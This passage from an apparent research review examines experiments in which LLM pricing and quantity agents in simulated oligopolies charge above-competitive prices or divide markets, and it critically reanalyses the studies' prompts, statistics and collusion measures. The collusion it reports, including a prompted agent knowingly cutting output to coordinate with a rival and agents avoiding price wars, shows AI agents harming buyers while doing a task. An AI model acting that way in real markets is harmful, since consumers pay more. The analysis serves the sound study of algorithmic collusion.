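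Sometimes even a whole simulation run is too small a unit of analysis. Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices, and each trained agent behaves almost identically every time it is run, so 40 runs of one agent provide little more information than a single run. They therefore treat the training run as the unit and repeat the training from different random seeds.

The eight GPT-5.2 runs vary widely. Their average price index is 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.72, so the data are compatible with an average halfway from Nash to monopoly and with one far above monopoly. The average profit index is 0.27 ± 0.53, which includes the Nash level of 0. If both firms always charged the average price, the profit index would be about 0.93. The actual average is far lower because the runs with prices far above monopoly earned less than Nash firms would.

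In this case the average does not describe a typical run. Tran and Yu classify only runs 4 and 8 as cartel-like, a quarter of the sample, and the exact 95% interval for that share is 3% to 65%. With so few runs, a full list of them with price and profit side by side is the most informative way to report the results.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' reporting is a reasonable model for larger samples. They made 90 runs per condition and report the average and standard deviation, the median collusion tier with its interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the runs), and the share of runs in each tier. Their "±" is a standard deviation, which measures how much runs differ, while Tran and Yu's is a confidence interval for the average. Only the confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows. For the eight GPT-5.2 runs, the standard deviation of the price index is 0.87.

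The 90 runs covered six model configurations, with 15 runs each. Three configurations used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. Runs of the same configuration share their models and prompts, so a result that holds across all 90 may still depend on the particular six configurations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also compared conditions using one average per configuration. Their test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear if the sign of each configuration's change were random. All six configurations had a lower average tier in markets with an automated system of fines and warnings than in ordinary markets. The p-value for this comparison was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ using individual runs and 0.031 using configuration averages, which is the smallest value a two-sided test can produce from six pairs, however large the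 effect.

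## Results when LLM agents choose quantities

When two LLM agents choose quantities against each other, they rarely settle at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Some pairs produce less than the equilibrium output, so buyers pay more. Others divide the products between themselves but produce so much that buyers benefit.

### Two products and a divided market

Lin and colleagues first ran their two-product market with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each firm had a cost of 40 for one product and 50 for the other, it specialised in its cheaper product almost at once. In all ten runs, the firms specialised more than they would at the Nash equilibrium. In eight of the ten, each firm settled near 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, and rarely tried anything else. When all costs were equal, the agents made roughly equal amounts of both products, although total output was sometimes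 close to the monopoly level.

Firms can each make 80 units of one product and 5 of the other without colluding. If the rival makes 80 units of its cheaper product, a firm's best response in that product is 10 units, which earn 50. Five units earn 37.50, so the firm gives up only 12.50 per period. It loses much more by overproducing its own main product, where cutting output from 80 units to 57.5 would earn it about 253 more.

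The 2025 revision of the study used six newer models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the representative GPT-4.1 run, with an HHI of 1.0 and a CSR of about 0.73, the firms both divided the market and restricted output. If each firm made a steady 62.5 units of its own product, it earned about 1,797 per period. It could have earned 176 (10%) more by also making about 19 units of its rival's product. The firms may have forgone that profit because they were colluding or because they never looked for it.

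Lin and colleagues compared the six models at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4.1 at three temperatures, with every cost equal to 50. They chart the HHI and CSR for each setting but give no averages in the text, so the comparison is qualitative. GPT-4.1 agents divided the market at all three temperatures. This is notable because GPT-4o agents had not done so when costs were equal, and because equal costs make a divided market harder to sustain. If each firm makes the monopoly quantity of 50 units of one product, either can raise its profit by a quarter, from 1,250 to 1,562.50, by adding 25 units of the other. When each firm's costs are 40 for its own product and 50 for its rival's, the monopoly quantity is 60 and the gain from also selling the rival's product is only a ninth.

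For each of Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, the study gives examples of runs with unequal costs in which the agents colluded. These examples show that market division can happen with each model, but not how often.

### What the prompt suggested

Lin and colleagues call their prompts intentionally vague and correctly stress that nobody commanded the agents to collude. But the prompt was not neutral. In it, they told the agents that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if this brought more profit, especially when marginal costs were high. When the two firms have opposite costs, following this advice leads them towards different products, and if both follow it, they divide the market.

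But the advice was conditional on profit, and in the GPT-4.1 run above, making none of the rival's product was not the most profitable choice. The prompt also urged agents that had settled on a strategy to vary their output of a product by 15 to 20 units in both directions, which works against market division. In that run, making 15 to 20 units of the abandoned product would have earned a firm about 169 to 176 more in the same period, so an agent following this advice should have found the gain on its first attempt.

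The agents therefore got the idea of dropping a product from the prompt, but the prompt does not explain why they did not go back to selling it. The obvious experiment is to rerun the markets without that sentence.

The agents' notes are mixed evidence about their motives. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that its rival had essentially left product B, where the price was 70 and the margin 30. Lin and colleagues take this passage as a clear sign that the agent stayed in one product to avoid retaliation. The agent did plan to watch for retaliation in product A, but it said it made little of A because the margin was thin. It had also noticed that the price of B did not fall when it made more, and it took this as a sign that it could expand. In this market, each extra unit lowers the price by 0.50 unless the rival makes less, so the agent had apparently mistaken the effect of its rival's withdrawal for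 buyers' willingness to take more at the same price.

In its notes, a Claude agent in the equal-cost market planned to check whether its competitor was "attempting coordination or market division". It also suggested producing up to 90 or 95 units of product A. Even with no rival, producing 90 units would lower the price to 55 and yield a profit of 450, compared with 1,250 at the monopoly output. An agent can therefore write about dividing the market while planning to produce far more than a cartel would.

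Lin and colleagues also say that firms did not return to a product once they had left it, but another Claude agent considered returning to product A. Its competitor had cut back on the product, and the agent saw a chance to re-enter at a profit. This is ordinary competitive reasoning, and a market division between agents that reason this way would not last long.

### A replication and its tiers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the unequal-cost experiment with newer models and a different prompt. They told the agents to explore many ways of dividing output between the products, but did not suggest cutting one product's output to zero. Specialisation was still common, so it does not depend on that suggestion.

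Each run gets a collusion tier based on how far specialisation (CV) and concentration (HHI) exceed their Nash values. For specialisation, the tier uses the firm with the higher excess. The last column gives the results for the 90 runs without rules against collusion.

| Tier | CV excess | HHI excess | Or both together | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, no evidence** | 0 or less | 0 or less | Both required | 0% |
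| **1, mild** | Above 0 | Above 0 | – | 11.1% |
| **2, moderate** | Above 0.25 | Above 0.15 | – | 17.8% |
| **3, strong** | Above 0.75 | Above 0.50 | CV above 0.50 and HHI above 0.30 | 21.1% |
| **4, severe** | Above 1.50 | Above 0.80 | CV above 1.00 and HHI above 0.50 | 50.0% |

A run qualifies for a tier from 1 upwards if it meets at least one of the conditions in that tier's row. The average tier was 3.10 and the median was 3.5.

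The word "severe" is misleading because the scale ignores price, total output and consumer surplus. At the Nash equilibrium, a firm already devotes 64% of its output to the product it makes more cheaply. It reaches tier 4 when that share passes about 84%, whatever its total output. The pattern of 80 and 5 units has a CV excess of 2.2, which counts as severe, although consumer surplus is a third higher than at the Nash equilibrium. If each firm instead makes 30 units of each product, the price is 70, the monopoly price, and both firms earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, but the run falls in tier 0.

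The profits in the study also make it doubtful that tier 4 means successful collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report an average "profit excess" of 26.63. The average total profit was 79,829, and the two firms together earn 2,889 per period at the Nash equilibrium. Dividing the first number by the second and subtracting 1 gives 26.63, so the measure compares the profit of a whole run with the Nash profit of a single period. In any run longer than 27 periods, Nash play would have earned more than 79,829. If the runs lasted 50 periods, as in the original experiment, the firms earned only about 55% of the Nash profit.

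Mixing models made little difference to the tiers:

| Models running the two firms | Average tier |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both | 3.20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

With 15 runs for each pairing and a standard deviation of about 1 across all runs, most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The similarity between pairings counts against the idea that agents specialise only when they recognise their own reasoning in a rival. Each firm has one product that costs it less to make, whichever model runs the other firm, so cost alone could produce much of the pattern.

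Adding a written ban on collusion and market division to the prompt hardly changed the average tier, which was 3.02. When both agents were GPT-5 Mini, the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The ban also told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, and concentrating on the cheaper product is an obvious way to try to do that.

### Two firms with one product

When firms sell only one product, they cannot divide products between them, so any departure from the equilibrium must change total output. Deshpande and Jacobson studied such a market, where price = 300/Q and each firm also chooses how much to invest in lowering its costs. They ran the experiments between August 2024 and March 2025, mostly with GPT-4.

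In nine runs with a GPT-4 agent controlling each firm, the average price over the last 50 periods ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash price, and the price passed 200% at times. Some agents produced only half the Nash quantity. Investment stayed much closer to its Nash level and never fell below about 80% of it. Profits were usually above the Nash level, though the firms did not always share the gain equally.

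In this market, total output is 9% below the Nash level at a price of 110% and 44% below it at a price of 180%. If both firms invest fully, their joint profit is 11% above the Nash level at the lower price and 56% above it at the higher price. The nine runs therefore range from a mild restriction of output to a drastic one.

The abstract reports prices "up to 200% above Nash equilibrium levels", but the prices in the body of the paper reach up to about 200% of the Nash level, which is 100% above it. A price 200% above Nash would be three times the Nash price and would require each firm to make only 50 units instead of 150.

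### Strategy or error

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. One of their reasons is that best-response play would have led back to the equilibrium from every state the agents reached. But this is a property of the game, so it would also hold if both agents had chosen their quantities at random.

Their argument from investment is a little better. Full investment was the most profitable choice throughout the nine runs, and the agents invested nearly that much. The argument is that agents who could optimise investment could have optimised output too. But investment is the easier decision, because the best choice is the maximum whatever the rival does, while the best quantity depends on the rival. The prompt also states the maximum and that the firm invested that much last time.

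The matches against simpler opponents are the strongest evidence. GPT-4 reached the Nash quantity against a rival that always played it, and average prices stayed within 1% of the Nash price of 1 against a best responder. A best-responding rival does not guarantee that price by itself. If GPT-4 had held its output at 100 units, the rival would have made 145 and the price would have been 1.22. GPT-4 itself must therefore have made close to 150 units on average. (GPT-4o was less reliable, and in one of its three runs the average price was 15% below the Nash level.)

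The Nash quantity was also the most profitable long-run output against a best responder in this market, though in the linear market with a cost of 50, a firm would earn more against such a rival by making 50 units than the Nash quantity of 33.3. A best responder never rewards a firm for holding back output. GPT-4 therefore held back output only where doing so could raise its profit, as one would expect from an agent that cooperates only with rivals that also cooperate.

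Another explanation is that an LLM agent may misjudge the effect of its own output when its rival is also experimenting. Both simpler opponents are predictable, so an agent facing one of them can vary its output and see how its profit changes. Another LLM agent varies its output as well. Suppose both firms start at the Nash quantity of 150 and one cuts to 120. Its profit falls from 60 to 58.3, and it learns that the cut was a mistake. If both cut to 120 in the same period, each earns 75, and each may attribute the gain to its own cut. Waltman found that the output of Q-learning firms could drift below the equilibrium in much this way, with no threat of punishment.

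Once output is low, the mistake is hard to discover. At a price of 180% of Nash, each firm makes about 83 units and earns 93. If its rival's output stays the same, a firm that adds 10 units earns 3.5 more, and even jumping straight to the best response of 140 units would earn it only 10% more. But if the rival adds 10 units, the firm's profit falls by 8.5. An agent that sees only its own results and total output could separate these effects with care, but mistakes happen, as when the GPT-4.1 agent misread its rival's withdrawal.

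In the printed example of a run between two LLMs, the price rose gradually and then stayed within a range. Agents that build up trust would produce that pattern, as would agents that drift. The matches against best responders make simple incompetence unlikely, but they do not show whether the agents understood what kept prices high.

### Five firms, and replacing the largest

Deshpande and Jacobson also ran markets with five GPT-4 firms, whose market shares at the Nash equilibrium were 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In three runs, average prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest produced more. In a similar market with six firms, average prices were up to 15% above the Nash level.

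All five firms used the same model and prompt template, yet the smallest one expanded its output. This matters for the question of strategy because it rules out a simple habit of producing little. The firm had good reason to expand, since if its four rivals each make five sixths of their Nash quantity, its best response is about 121 units, compared with 50 at the equilibrium. Its profit was more than double the Nash level, but that level is very low. Its equilibrium margin is only 0.05 per unit, so a 12% price rise more than triples the margin.

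In a further experiment, Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest firm's LLM agent, and then those of the two largest firms, with a program that always played its best response. Prices fell with one replacement and came close to the Nash level with two. In the six-firm market, average prices were within 5% of the Nash level with one replacement and about equal to it with two. They conclude that regulating a few dominant firms could be enough to disrupt collusion.

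However, much of that fall comes directly from the switching firms' higher output, not from any response by the other firms. Suppose all five firms make five sixths of their Nash quantities, so the price is 20% above Nash. If the largest firm switches to its best response and the other four change nothing, the price drops to about 10% above Nash. If the two largest both switch, it drops to 4% above. The remaining LLM agents did move closer to their own Nash quantities, so they seem to have responded as well, but the price reduction alone is weak evidence of how they responded. A regulator would also need to know the demand equation to check whether a firm was playing its best response, and the two authors accept that enforcement could be difficult in a changing market.

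### Agents that know the profit formula

If the agents know how their profit depends on both quantities, their low output can't be explained by a failure to learn how the market works. Yao and colleagues gave agents running on Google's Gemini Pro the formula for a market equivalent to price = 15 − Q with no costs, and told them how many rounds there would be.

Both agents began at the Nash quantity of 5 units and earned 25 each. In round 2, agent 1 cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, so agent 1 earned 24 and agent 2 earned 30. Agent 1 then reduced its output to 3.75, half the monopoly output, and agent 2 followed, first to 4 and then to 3.75. By round 5, each was earning 28.1.

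This looks much more like deliberate cooperation than the runs with GPT-4 did, because accidental drift would not normally begin with one firm knowingly accepting lower profit. Agent 1 had the formula and could calculate that its first cut would lower its own profit unless agent 2 also cut. It then cut further before the two quantities were equal.

Yao and colleagues then set agent 2's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and agent 1 raised its output from 3.75 to 5. When they then cut agent 2's output to 2.5, agent 1 returned to 3.75. They call agent 1's increase retaliation, but most of it would have been profitable anyway, since the best response to 5.625 is about 4.7.

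Cooperation also weakened near the end of the game. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5. These agents cooperated at first and defected only late, whereas backward induction predicts defection from the first round.

It is unclear how much of this came from the prompt. With a plain instruction to maximise total profit over all rounds, the agents changed their quantities very slowly, and the result depended on their starting point. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a more elaborate prompt to encourage cooperation, but they print only the version for their resource-bidding game. It explains that all agents gain if they all bid less, and tells each agent to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it. The quick concessions in the Cournot game fit this kind of prompt better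 than the plain one. If the Cournot agents had a similar prompt, they were carrying out a collusive strategy supplied by the researchers, and the experiment shows that they could follow it, not that they would invent it. The study also doesn't report how many times the Cournot game was run, so readers can't tell how typical the path was.

Yao and colleagues use the agents' quantities to calculate θ, the weight each agent places on its rival's profit, which runs from 0 at the Nash equilibrium to 1 at the joint optimum. They describe the rise in θ as growing trust, but it is the fall in output expressed on another scale and not separate evidence of what the agents thought.

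Cooperation depended on the firms being similar. When the gap between the two agents' valuations (which play the role of costs) was small, the agents continued to act alike. Above a certain gap, they switched abruptly to playing close to best responses. Unequal firms have no obvious fair split when there is only one product and they can't pay each other.

Yao and colleagues also tried leaving the time horizon out of the prompt. The agents then seemed to waver at random between short-term and long-term play, their quantities became unstable, and the results depended heavily on the model. An unstated horizon may explain some of the variation between runs in the other quantity experiments.

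## Results when LLM agents choose prices

LLM agents usually end up pricing above the Bertrand–Nash level, but the gap varies greatly with the prompt, the model and the number of firms. Most of the experiments use the same logit market, so their prices are easy to compare. With two firms, the Bertrand–Nash price is 1.473 and the joint monopoly price is 1.925.

### One market, two prompts

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, now several generations old. For each of two prompts, they ran 21 markets of 300 periods and scored the last 50 periods. The prompts differ only in a few lines after the statement of the goal. Both tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" repeats that profit is the goal and warns against anything that undermines it. The "undercutting prompt" allows risky or aggressive experiments and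 reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the Bertrand–Nash level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.689 and the median was 1.663. Each firm earned 28.6 per period on average, compared with 22.3 at the Nash equilibrium and 33.75 at the monopoly outcome, which gives a profit index of 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The evidence for a difference between the prompts is much stronger for price (p < 0.00001) than for profit (p < 0.05), which makes sense if some pairs priced above the monopoly level and lost sales.

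To test whether the undercutting prompt lowered prices by supplying a fact the agents lacked, Fish and colleagues asked new agents with each prompt whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more. All 20 answers under each prompt were yes, so the reminder worked by emphasizing information the agents already had.

The profit prompt also produced higher prices when demand varied randomly from period to period. When one firm's product was better than the other's, prices stayed supracompetitive with both prompts, but the gap between the prompts was only marginally significant, with 12 runs per prompt.

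Wording mattered in an auction too. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits earned 11.5% of that value on average. Agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. (Two bidders who offered almost nothing and won equally often would earn about 50% each.)

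In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the duopoly with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, again in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.2 and the median 29.2. They describe both price and profit as about halfway between Nash and monopoly, which fits the medians. Calculated from the averages, the price index is 0.70 and the profit index is 0.43. Two firms that always charged 1.79 would each earn 32.5, so some runs, or some firms within runs, had prices far from the average.

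GPT-4 had come close to the full monopoly profit with the same prompt, so the newer model colluded less successfully, though the program also passed on the instructions slightly differently. Results are unstable even for a single model. Tran and Yu's eight shorter runs with GPT-5.2 had an average price index of 1.23.

### How the agents respond to a rival's price

To find out what kept prices high, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on the two prices of the period before:

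price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price + error.

The regression uses periods 101 to 300 of the GPT-4 runs. It includes a separate constant for each firm in each run, so a lasting difference in price level does not count as a response.

| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Own last price (a)** | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| **Rival's last price (b)** | 0.103 | 0.022 |

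If the rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period, an agent with the profit prompt charges on average 0.010 less in the next period, 0.005 less in the one after, and so on. If the rival keeps its price down, the agent's reduction builds up to 0.020. With the undercutting prompt, the reduction reaches only 0.003, and the coefficient on the rival's price is significant only at the 10% level.

Fish and colleagues regard this pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, which is steeper and more persistent under the prompt that produced higher prices. The agents responded in the direction this interpretation predicts, but by too little. Prices in this market are strategic complements, so a firm that cares only about current profit would respond to a cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by about 0.04. A punishment should be larger than this best response, but the agents' cuts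 were smaller.

A response of this size also would not deter a firm from undercutting. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.662. If the other responds as the coefficients for the profit prompt imply, it ends up charging about 1.87, and the firm that undercut earns about 39 per period instead of 34.

The agents may respond more sharply to a large price cut than to the small changes that dominate an average, but the regression cannot show this. Its estimate also reflects periods in which both agents lowered their prices independently.

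### Implanting sentences about price wars

Fish and colleagues also searched the agents' written plans for evidence of their motives. They split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mention a price war. About 60% of these come from runs with the profit prompt, although the two prompts produced almost equal numbers of sentences overall. Fish and colleagues sorted the 239 sentences by meaning with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They found that 221 of the sentences were closer to reference sentences about avoiding a price war than to ones about starting one.

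A sentence in an agent's notes need not affect its price, so Fish and colleagues tested for an effect directly:

1. Reset a finished run to the moment before one of periods 2 to 13.
2. Replace one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and erase its insights.
3. Let the agent choose a price, and compare it with the price it originally chose in that period.

They did this with three sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs, giving 3,024 comparisons. Implanting one of these sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. Four sentences in favour of undercutting, tested the same way, lowered it by 0.038.

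Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because it happened in both experiments and the prices moved in opposite directions. The two kinds of sentence put prices 0.077 apart, or 17% of the distance from Nash to monopoly. This is good evidence that what an agent writes in its notes affects what it charges. (The p-values overstate the certainty somewhat, since thousands of the comparisons come from the same 42 runs.)

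The implanted-sentence test is weaker evidence that worry about price wars keeps prices high in ordinary runs. The implanted sentence was the only one in the notes, whereas fewer than 0.3% of the sentences that agents wrote themselves mention a price war. The test also measures single prices early in a run, when agents are still exploring, rather than prices in the final 50 periods.

Fish and colleagues respond to the point about rarity by comparing the two prompts. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt and by 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. They infer that the profit prompt had already made its agents inclined to avoid price wars, even when the agents didn't mention this in their notes. Sentences about undercutting had a larger effect with the profit prompt, lowering prices by 0.050, compared with 0.025 with the undercutting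 prompt. But if agents with the profit prompt were already charging more by then, their prices had less room to rise and more room to fall, which would explain both differences even if the agents weren't worried about price wars.

The results for the prompt with an instruction to prefer early profit fit the price-war explanation poorly. This prompt was based on the undercutting prompt, but concern about price wars was 1.8 times as likely to appear in its plans, and even slightly more likely than in plans written under the profit prompt. Yet the average price was practically the same as with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model think about it more. If so, two opposite effects must have cancelled out almost exactly. A simpler reading is that concern about price wars explains little of the difference between the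 prompts.

### Patience

Keppo and colleagues wrote a discount factor into each agent's prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for one meant to consider only the current period. In the two-firm logit market, firms can sustain the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to the Nash price if both discount factors are above about 0.39. With DeepSeek-R1, a pair with one agent of each type charged 10% more than the Nash price, compared with 22% more for two patient agents.

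The mixed pair's price is higher than the theory of collusion predicts. In the model Keppo and colleagues use to derive their predictions, collusion requires both firms to be patient, so one impatient firm should bring the price all the way down to the Nash level.

Collusion may not be needed to explain the remaining 10%. A patient firm whose rival always plays its best response can permanently raise its price, knowing that the rival will raise its price by less. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership. In this market, the leader's most profitable price is about 1.64, and the rival's best response is about 1.54. These prices average 8% above the Nash price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.653 and the impatient one at 1.602, so leadership could account for most of the increase.

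They also repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. The values in the last column below are calculated as if both firms charged the average price.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Compared with Nash | Implied profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 2.312 | +57% | 0.14 |
| **Both patient, one with less data** | 2.087 | +42% | 0.83 |
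| **One patient, one impatient** | 1.999 | +36% | 0.96 |
| **Both impatient** | 1.046 | −29% | −1.75 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between the agents weaken collusion here as well. A difference in patience or data did lower the price, but it also brought the price closer to the monopoly level, which maximises joint profit. Two patient agents overshot that level by so much that they gave up most of the possible gain. Firms and buyers would therefore both prefer the mixed pair, though buyers would still pay more than the monopoly price.

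The impatient pair's prices are just as far from the theoretical prediction. Against a rival charging 1.046, a firm that cared only about current profit would charge about 1.33 and earn more than three times as much as it would by matching its rival. Theory predicts prices near cost when products are identical, but these products are not. GPT-5-mini clearly responded to the stated discount factor, but its prices moved much too far in both directions for a profit-maximising firm.

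### More than two firms

Economists expect collusion to become harder as firms are added, since each firm has more to gain by undercutting and more rivals to watch. Keppo and colleagues ran markets with up to five patient DeepSeek-R1 agents and report that collusion persists with three firms, weakens with four and fails with five.

However, they compare every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two firms. The Nash price falls as more firms enter, so this comparison makes larger markets look more competitive than they are. The table below shows both benchmarks recomputed for each number of firms.

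| Firms | Observed price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Above two-firm Nash | Above own Nash | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

On the price index, collusion weakens with more than three firms but does not disappear. Four firms priced about as far above their own Nash price as two firms did above theirs. Five firms still priced 15% above their Nash price, and that figure is an understatement because Keppo and colleagues recorded only the lowest price in the last period, instead of an average over the firms, when a market did not converge.

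The three-firm result's perfect match with the monopoly price is suspicious because that price is exactly 2.00, a round number that agents might choose for its own sake. One agent justified choosing 2.00 by saying that it matched its competitors' prices.

The finding that five firms never converged also depends on the test. A run counts as converged, and ends, once all prices have stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 periods in a row. Five firms are less likely to meet this condition than two, even if each agent behaves the same way, because any one firm's stray price restarts the count. The test measures only whether prices are similar, so a run can pass without prices being high or steady.

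### Mixing models from different providers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in a four-firm logit market, using a shortened version of the profit prompt. The agents used the cheapest current models from four providers, with reasoning set to the lowest available level: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, and calculated the scores from the last 50 periods.

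In the table, "settled" means that prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods. The last column compares the profit index of a mixed market with the average for markets in which all four firms use the same model, taken from those in the mixed market.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Price index | Runs settled, of 20 | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 19 | – |
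| Gemini only | 0.72 | 1.33 | 19 | – |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 | – |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 1.78 | 0 | – |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 1.03 | 20 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.68 | 14 | +0.25 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 1.01 | 1 | +0.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.32 | 16 | −0.19 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.30 | 3 | −0.36 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.15 |
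| All four | 0.02 | 0.11 | 5 | −0.38 |

With the same market and prompt, the profit index ranges from −0.15 to 0.79 depending on the model, when both firms use the same one. GPT-5 nano's score is negative even though the price drifted to more than 0.3 above the monopoly level in 14 of its 20 runs. At those prices, the firms lost sales and buyers were worse off than under a cartel, so the negative score is not evidence of competition.

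Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.38). The pooled figure averages effects that point in opposite directions, but most of the individual effects are uncertain. After a correction for testing seven combinations, only the drop in the market with all four models remains significant, and only on one of Lee's two tests. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT was −0.30 in the first batch of runs and +0.43 in the second, so the average effect for that pair is not very informative.

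Lee attributes the pattern to each model's opening price and to when it stops changing its price. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. A market that starts at a higher price tends to settle at a higher price, so two Gemini agents raise the market price, though a single Gemini agent among three other models does not. In four of the Gemini-only runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half its Nash profit. Some of what the index counts as a disposition to collude may therefore be a tendency to open at a certain price and then stop changing it.

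The agents' notes in this experiment are also evidence against a simple link between worry about price wars and high prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of periods and Claude agents in 4%, yet markets with only Claude agents were far more collusive. However, agents may write about price wars because they are in one.

Agents that undercut their rivals earn more than the agents that keep prices high. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the six two-model combinations, DeepSeek ranked first, always earning more than its partner, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there. Fish and colleagues found the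 same pattern when they gave the two GPT-4 firms different prompts. Both firms charged supracompetitive prices, but the agent with the profit prompt charged more and the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. A firm choosing between pricing agents would therefore have reason to pick the one that undercuts, which could lower prices over time.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

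Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile when agents differ, while Lee finds that differences alone do not reduce it. They disagree mostly because their studies varied different things.

| | Keppo and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| **What differs between firms** | Patience, data, type of algorithm or model size | The provider's model |
| **Firms in a mixed market** | 2 | 4 |
| **Runs per condition** | 10, or 5 with GPT-5-mini | 20 |
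| **Length of a run** | Until prices align, at most 1,000 periods | 200 periods |
| **Main score** | Price relative to Nash | Profit index |

The theory of repeated games predicts that collusion should suffer when firms differ in patience, which affects their goals, or in data, which affects what they can notice. The DeepSeek-R1 pairs' score on the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.32 when one agent was impatient, and to 0.23 when one could not see its rival's past prices. Lee's firms all had the same goal and information, so neither mechanism applied.

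The two studies agree where they overlap. Keppo and colleagues also paired two DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes with the same patience and data, and the price index fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.67. The pair took more than twice as long to align, 458 periods instead of 195, but the larger difference between Lee's models did not generally slow alignment. In markets without GPT-5 nano, mixed pairs settled about as often as pairs of the same model (50 of 60 runs versus 52 of 60).

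The effect of changing an agent's partner also depends on how well the original pair colluded. Two identical DeepSeek-R1 agents already colluded well, so a new partner could lower the score further than it could raise it. Two of Lee's four models colluded little or not at all by themselves. One of them was DeepSeek's, and pairing it with Gemini raised profits well above the average of what the two models earned separately.

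It isn't clear that mixing different types of algorithm disrupts collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a Q-learning firm, the pair never converged in 1,000 periods, and the price was 2% above Nash if the Q-learning firm had stopped learning and 8% if it had not. As in the five-firm market, these figures use the lower of the two prices in the last period, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 22% for two LLM agents. The Q-learning firms had also trained against each other before meeting an LLM, and Calvano and colleagues had found that trained Q-learning firms lose most of their collusion with any unfamiliar partner, even another Q-learning firm. The drop may therefore come from the change of partner rather than the difference between the algorithms.

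The Q-learning firms seem to get little training. At the exploration rate that Keppo and colleagues state, each firm makes only about 250 random experiments in total, while each firm in Calvano and colleagues' market had 3,375 Q-values to learn.

Other pairings show that a different kind of rival can raise or lower prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired an LLM agent with a simple program in a market with identical products. The program raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From period 3 the LLM agent matched its price exactly, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. Both prices reached the ceiling, which was also the monopoly price, in period 21 and stayed there. Another rival, a faster learning program that could see the LLM agent's prices,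 stayed just below them and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the LLM agent gave up and both prices fell. These are illustrations, and the climb to the ceiling is a single run, but they are enough to show that mixing algorithms does not always protect buyers.

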